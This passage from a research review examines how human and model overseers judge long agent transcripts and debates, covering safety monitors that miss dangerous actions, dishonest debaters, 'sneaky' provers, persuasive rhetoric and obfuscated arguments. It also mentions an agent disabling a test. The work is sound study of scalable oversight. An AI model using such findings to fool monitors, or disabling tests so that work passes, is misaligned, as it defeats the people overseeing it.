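Chroma also added sentences that resembled the answer, such as one about the best writing tip from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. A long coding transcript can contain many details that similarly resemble the one a reviewer is looking for. For example, an agent might skip several outdated tests for good reasons before it skips one it should have run.

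Someone reviewing an agent usually has a harder task than this, because nobody has told them which fact to look for. If they look for faults and find none, they will probably approve the work, whether or not it is well written. Reviewers who lose track of evidence can therefore approve more faulty work without being any more influenced by polish.

Safety monitors, models that check transcripts for dangerous actions, can have the same problem on a larger scale. Several recent monitors missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity, though some others have stayed accurate on longer transcripts.

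Longer records can also make monitors stricter. When monitors reviewed more steps at a time, correct and false rejections rose together, largely because the monitors didn't see the results of the intermediate steps. This mainly reflects a lower threshold for rejection, whereas being swayed by a smooth account would make monitors accept more. The lower threshold may be sensible, because a monitor that sees a command without its output has less evidence that the command was harmless.

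### Hard judgements in shorter texts

A task can be too hard for a reviewer without being especially long. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research. A proposal is usually much shorter than an agent's record, but judging one requires a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

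When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models' general progress had evidently not made them reliable at this task, but the results don't establish that models have become worse at judging research. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, so the original result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

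A judge who can't tell which proposal is better should be right about half the time, so one who is reliably wrong must be responding to something that the experts' preferred proposals lack. That could be a polished style, ambition or technical detail, and the scores don't show which. With 92 pairs, a score would have to be below about 40% before luck became an unlikely explanation.

TASTE shows that model judges can be poor at telling better proposals from worse ones, even when the proposals aren't very long. Testing whether style influences the judges more on the hardest pairs would require a further experiment with plain and polished versions of the same proposals.

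### Visible trouble and apparent diligence

None of the attribution benchmarks varies the wording of a record while keeping the agent's actions the same, so they provide no estimate of b5, which is how the effect of polish changes as records get longer. The benchmarks do offer some clues about what reviewers rely on when they can't trace an error to its source.

One surface cue is where an error becomes visible. Xia and colleagues found that reviewers often wrongly blamed the agents that verify results or retrieve information. They suggest that earlier mistakes tend to surface in these agents' work, and that the bias is stronger in longer runs. These agents were also among the most common true causes, so reviewers had some reason to suspect them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in runs where the decisive error was in an instruction from one agent to another. Even with RCTA, the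 reviewer placed the error an average of 24 steps too late.

Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process theory would predict this, because an error message is easier to notice than the decision that led to it. Reviewers who rely on the error message are still using evidence about the work.

A result from TRAIL is more compatible with reviewers judging by general impressions. Deshpande and colleagues compared the overall scores that models and people gave each record. On research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human scores, although it scored below 5% on finding both the type and the location of errors. It apparently judged each record sensibly as a whole while missing most of the specific errors.

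The model may have relied on substance that is easy to see, such as whether the agent reached an answer. It may also have been influenced by how competent the record sounded. Its agreement with people doesn't rule that out, because the same impressions could have influenced them too.

Long runs also give agents more opportunities to appear diligent. In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly hotel prices for the totals for a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different mistake, in the budget for food and activities, but left the hotel costs unchanged. A reviewer could easily, and wrongly, take that genuine correction as a sign that the agents had checked the whole budget carefully.

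Methods that shorten a record may also remove some of its polish. In the LongRCA runs, Luo and colleagues limited the agents' reasoning to 500 characters per step and tool outputs to 1,500, but did not limit the length of the actions. Reviewers may have done slightly better because they had less to read or because they saw less of the agents' own account. The same ambiguity arose when Anthropic removed agents' prose and tool outputs from what its command approver sees. Cutting equal amounts of text from the reasoning in one version and the tool outputs in another would help separate the two explanations.

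## Oversight methods tested with limited time, long texts or hard questions

Experiments on scalable oversight deliberately use overseers who lack the time, text or expertise to check an answer themselves, so they depend on what an AI system or another person tells them. The researchers know the right answer and can count how often overseers reach it. These overseers have good reason to judge an argument by how convincing it sounds, but most of the experiments recorded only whether the verdict was right.

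### Long stories and a short clock

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the usual design, known as sandwiching. The model is more capable than the non-experts in the study but less capable than the experts, who can do the task reliably. The non-experts have to get good answers out of the model, which knows more than they do but often makes mistakes. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to judge how well the non-experts did. In practice, researchers often replace the experts with an answer key.

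Many of these experiments use *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories, published by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). The texts average about 5,200 tokens, and Bowman and colleagues estimate that one takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. To identify the hard questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text and a few more seconds to answer. About half of the questions counted as hard because most of the five got them wrong. Groups of three people who had read the whole text voted on the answers and got 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones right.

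The hard questions are mostly hard because their answers are difficult to find quickly. People who had read the whole text judged that the answer required a third or more of it in only 26% of their ratings of hard questions, compared with 22% for easy questions. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 20 of the stories, found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most questions. These questions therefore resemble the billing example, where the flaw is in one place and anyone who reads that part can recognise it. They are a weaker test of whether a reviewer can connect a setting changed at one step with a failure much later. The average text is also only about a hundredth as long as a 500,000-token coding record.

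Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer each QuALITY question and let them chat with a language model that had the whole story. Another group answered questions from MMLU, a test that has no long texts but often requires specialist knowledge.

| Correct answers | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66.9% | 65.6% |
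| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 86.0% | 78.0% |

The time limit clearly made people less accurate. Four hurried readers voting together got 50.0% of the QuALITY questions right without the model, whereas unhurried readers got 93.5%. (Each group had only four people, because the researchers excluded one person per group who did very well without help.)

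Help from the model also made people much more confident. On 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, the four assisted readers' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 88% of those answers were right.

People sometimes accepted the model's false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to people's limited knowledge and limited ability to check facts. With the QuALITY stories, people had no time to read the text, but they could quickly test a claim by asking the model for a quotation and searching the text for it. The researchers didn't vary how confident the model sounded, so these observations don't measure how much its confidence influenced people's judgments.

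Recchia and colleagues later obtained the conversations and questioned whether people had been overseeing the model. On MMLU, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people who sent none did best. This fits a strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. With this strategy, a person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person never catches an error, but the advantage will shrink as models come to know whatever people know. However, people may also have sent more messages about questions they found hard, which would produce the same pattern. The number of messages made no difference on QuALITY, where people rarely knew the answer in advance.

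### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In AI debate, two debaters defend different answers and a less informed judge picks one. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest debater can show the judge the flaws in the other side's case.

The first tests with QuALITY were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story, which they could all open. Some also saw short extracts that a writer had picked to support each answer, and others saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

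In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and slightly lower at 120 than at 90. The typical worker in the main experiment finished in about a minute, so a longer limit may not have led to more reading.

A second experiment tested whether people needed to hear each side answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after reading counter-arguments. Their error rate was 20.4% the first time and 20.7% the second. Judges who saw only extracts made slightly fewer errors (17.1% and 17.5%), but the difference was not significant, and it disappeared when the researchers penalised wrong answers more than abstentions.

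Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different set-up. Judges couldn't open the story, but human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time (consultancy). Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, perhaps because it was bad at defending wrong answers.

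The judges decided when to stop, and the researchers charged them for length. A judge's score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

An extra round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to improve the first term by more than 0.05. On average, a round improved it by 0.09 in human debates but only 0.01 in human consultancies. Even so, judges let consultancies run for 4.0 rounds on average and ended debates after 2.7. The longer sessions were less informative, but this doesn't show that length made the judges worse, because judges probably continue when they are unsure.

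Michael and colleagues also read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per session. This is one of the few attempts to count errors that come from surface impressions. The percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
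| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge went by superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% |

Style contributed to at most five of the 24 wrong verdicts in debates. Missed arguments and missing evidence were more common causes, which suggests these judges usually went wrong because they missed or lacked relevant information. But style's influence is hard to detect, since a judge who found one debater more impressive might sincerely credit the quality of the evidence. The researchers also looked only at wrong verdicts, so they couldn't check whether style influenced right ones as often.

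Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found similar causes when language models did the arguing. Most wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the honest debater argued badly, often choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key evidence.

Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may come from the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the source text. It also cites 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which weak language models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate helped less on those tasks than on tasks where the source text was hidden from the judge.

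Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. According to Recchia and colleagues, adding an opponent in this setting gave no consistent advantage overall. With an opponent, judges did better when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. This could happen only because judges became less willing to accept any answer, since an opponent who always objects gives them a reason to reject sound answers as well as flawed ones.

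In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. Among those with mainstream views who were initially right, about 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised confidence more among people who were wrong both before and after. A one-sided case can evidently mislead people who would have done better without it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from style and how much from selective facts.

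### Evaluators who know the model is usually right

In a consultancy with random assignment, the adviser is wrong half of the time and judges know it. But real overseers usually face a system with a good record. To test how knowing about a good record affects overseers, Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, that could help them check its answer.

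The research questions didn't help. Evaluators who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4 got 75%, so an evaluator who accepted all its answers would have done slightly better than average, with a J of zero. Ten other people who worked without any AI answers averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 evaluators. An average from ten people is uncertain, but 20 minutes of research by someone who had already seen the model's answer evidently added little.

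Evaluators became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". This reasoning can be reasonable. If a model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, then someone who finds no problem should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to about 81%.

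But people who find a problem should lose nearly all their confidence, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57% in this example. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people overlooked contradictory evidence, gave it too little weight, or gave too much weight to details that checked out. Their research was of some use, because they became more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong.

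Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. The model's reputation influenced how people read the evidence, which is more like trusting a text because it comes from *Consumer Reports* than admiring smooth prose. A plainer writing style might not have changed that. The researchers didn't vary the tone of the answers or how hard they were to check, so they can't say whether reputation matters more when answers are harder to check.

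In a smaller experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Overall accuracy was not significantly different (73% with the arguments and 69% without), but people who had read both arguments were right more often when the model's own answer was wrong. This finding is somewhat encouraging, but it was exploratory, and the main experiment didn't test it again.

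### Rhetoric in debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. The researchers then had a model rewrite only one side's later speeches, in one of four ways. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 resulting debates, four of which had no rewriting.

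Across all four kinds of rewriting, verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win 58.6% of the time after rewriting, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.4. Giving the opponent a chance to reply evidently did not eliminate the effect.

| How the speeches changed | What else changed | Shift towards that side (95% interval) |
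|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Nothing intended | 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Longer speeches | One more supporting reason | 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Early information given more prominence | The order of the evidence | 9.2 points (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0) |

No single kind of rewriting had a significant effect. Longer speeches came closest (p = 0.052), but the p-value rises to 0.209 after a correction for testing four effects. The estimates are all similar, so the groups of about 80 people each were most likely too small to detect an effect.

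Only the jargon comes close to a pure surface cue. The longer speeches contained an extra reason, which could fairly persuade someone, and a judge who overlooks a fallacy has missed a flaw in the argument itself. The combined figure of 8.6 points therefore reflects both susceptibility to style and weaker checking.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The result therefore applies to rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and the same kinds of rewriting would probably have less effect without this filter. But if developers trained models to win debates, the training would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way.

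Every debate had six speeches, and in the "longer" version one side said more than the other, so the experiment did not test debate length. It can show whether the side that talks more tends to win, but not whether jargon would sway people more in a debate ten times as long. It therefore gives a rough estimate of b2, the weight of a cue at one length, but no estimate of b5. If the 369 people had been split between short and long debates, a difference of less than about 11 points would have been hard to detect.

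Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the four mysteries and second in the other two, so the mysteries where it spoke first may just have been easier.

People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps noticing the rhetoric made them discount it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

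### Arguments too long for anyone to check

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point out the flaw in the other side's argument. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, that argument is so long that neither the honest debater nor the judge can tell which step is wrong.

Suppose a dishonest debater's conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. There are a thousand basic steps, one of which is false. The judge doesn't have time to read them all, so the debate follows a single path:

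1. The opponent challenges one of the ten main claims.
2. The debater gives the ten claims that support it, and the opponent challenges one of those.
3. The debater gives the ten basic steps beneath that one, and the opponent picks a step for the judge to check.

If the opponent knows where the flaw is, the judge reaches it after reading thirty lines. If the opponent is sure that the conclusion is false but can't locate the flaw, a random path through the argument reaches it one time in a thousand, and the rest of the time the judge checks a step that is true. A sound argument of the same size would produce the same kind of debate if a dishonest opponent insisted that it contained an error.

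The billing example isn't obfuscated, because any opponent who had read the transcript could point to the edit that disabled the test. A better example of obfuscation would be an agent that forecasts the cost of a new payment system from 400 assumptions. Each assumption is a little too optimistic but looks defensible, and no single one is the flaw.

A judge who faces such an argument has only indirect signs to go by, such as each side's confidence, its record and how orderly its case looks. The fallback claim is most plausible here, but judges could instead answer that they don't know. Michael and colleagues hope that very complex debates will end in that kind of stalemate, though they found that judges who reported being at least 90% sure were overconfident.

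Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, which proposes a form of debate designed to reduce the threat from arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Experiments with people have mostly used stories and puzzles short enough for an informed debater to know well, so they are a poor test of how judges respond to such arguments.

### Making the overseer's job easier

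If cognitive load makes overseers rely on surface cues, reducing the load should make those cues matter less. Better accuracy alone wouldn't confirm this. Suppose a reviewer accepts 60% of polished flawed work and 20% of plain flawed work, or 40% overall if the two are equally common, and a critique lowers the overall figure to 20%. The reviewer may now accept 20% of both kinds, so that polish no longer has any effect. Or the reviewer may accept about 33% of the polished work and 7% of the plain work. Polish would then still multiply the odds of acceptance by about six, and the reviewer would have become better at rejecting flaws in general, or simply stricter. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only if they compare polished and plain work both with and without the critique.

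The experiments on critiques, summaries, decomposition and checkable writing have mostly not tested whether overseers rely more on surface impressions as transcripts grow longer and more complex. They do show which kinds of help let overseers make better use of the substance of what they are judging.

Short extracts, the simplest kind of help, benefited hurried readers in the one-turn debate study, but adding arguments to them did not. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges did well after seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. These results support the idea that overseers with limited time can use substance if someone shows it to them, as Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel predicts. In both cases, though, someone who knew the whole text had to choose the extracts.

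Critiques are the best-tested form of help for overseers in recent work. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In each pair, a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model also argued for its own solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model could agree or disagree with it.

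With three of the pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones as before. J therefore rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10, which is better evidence of improved discrimination than a fall in false acceptance alone. By contrast, when judges heard only the first model defend its solution, they were more inclined to accept it whether or not it was right.

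With the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference, and the judges seem to have checked less when it was present. The researchers read samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B in 61–67% without and 25–53% with. These judges tended to summarise what the critic had said and treat it as testimony. The three more successful judges kept checking in nearly all cases.

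Help can therefore reduce an overseer's work without improving the verdict. The overseer can also be swayed by how confident the critic sounds. Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy and checking but did not vary the critic's tone, so it is unknown whether the judges that stopped checking also became easier to impress.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the three successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The extra length did not make these judges noticeably worse, but even the full debates were short compared with an agent's transcript. People's accuracy had also stayed about the same in the second round of the earlier QuALITY experiment.

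Decomposition breaks a judgement into smaller ones. Recchia and colleagues tried a mild version by giving evaluators six research questions. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions asked about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The researchers suggest that the questions may have added to the evaluators' cognitive load. If so, the experiment doesn't test the effect of reducing that load.

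Recchia and colleagues also tested automated decomposition. Their program split a model's answer into separate factual claims, checked each claim with a web search, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet combine the results into a verdict. This did no better than asking a model the question directly. One possible reason is that an argument can be wrong even if every fact in it is right, as when a lawyer cites a real rule that doesn't apply to the case. The method and models predate 2026, so current systems may do better.

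Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several summaries of an agent's work by accuracy, time and confidence. They didn't write polished and plain versions of each summary, so their study is also limited as evidence about surface cues.

Another approach trains the AI system to write work that is easier to check. *FindTheFlaws*, a 2026 paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes a 2024 method in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, to produce solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could assess. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write convincing but wrong solutions, so that the verifier would learn to resist them. Elasky and colleagues note that the training aims for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

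Legible solutions should take less effort to check, but clear writing is also a surface cue. A reader may find an error sooner because the writing is clear, or may take the clarity as a sign that there is no error. To measure how much readers rely on this cue, an experiment would have to give them sound and flawed solutions in both legible and ordinary styles, and check whether the legible style makes them reject more flawed solutions without rejecting more sound ones.

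*FindTheFlaws* also notes that most oversight experiments score only the verdict and give far less attention to whether the judge found the real problem. To make this testable, it provides five collections of problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on most of the errors. One subset contains arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is wrong but an incorrect explanation of why. In the billing example, a reviewer who rejected the work because the closing message sounded too brief would get full marks for the verdict without having noticed the disabled test.
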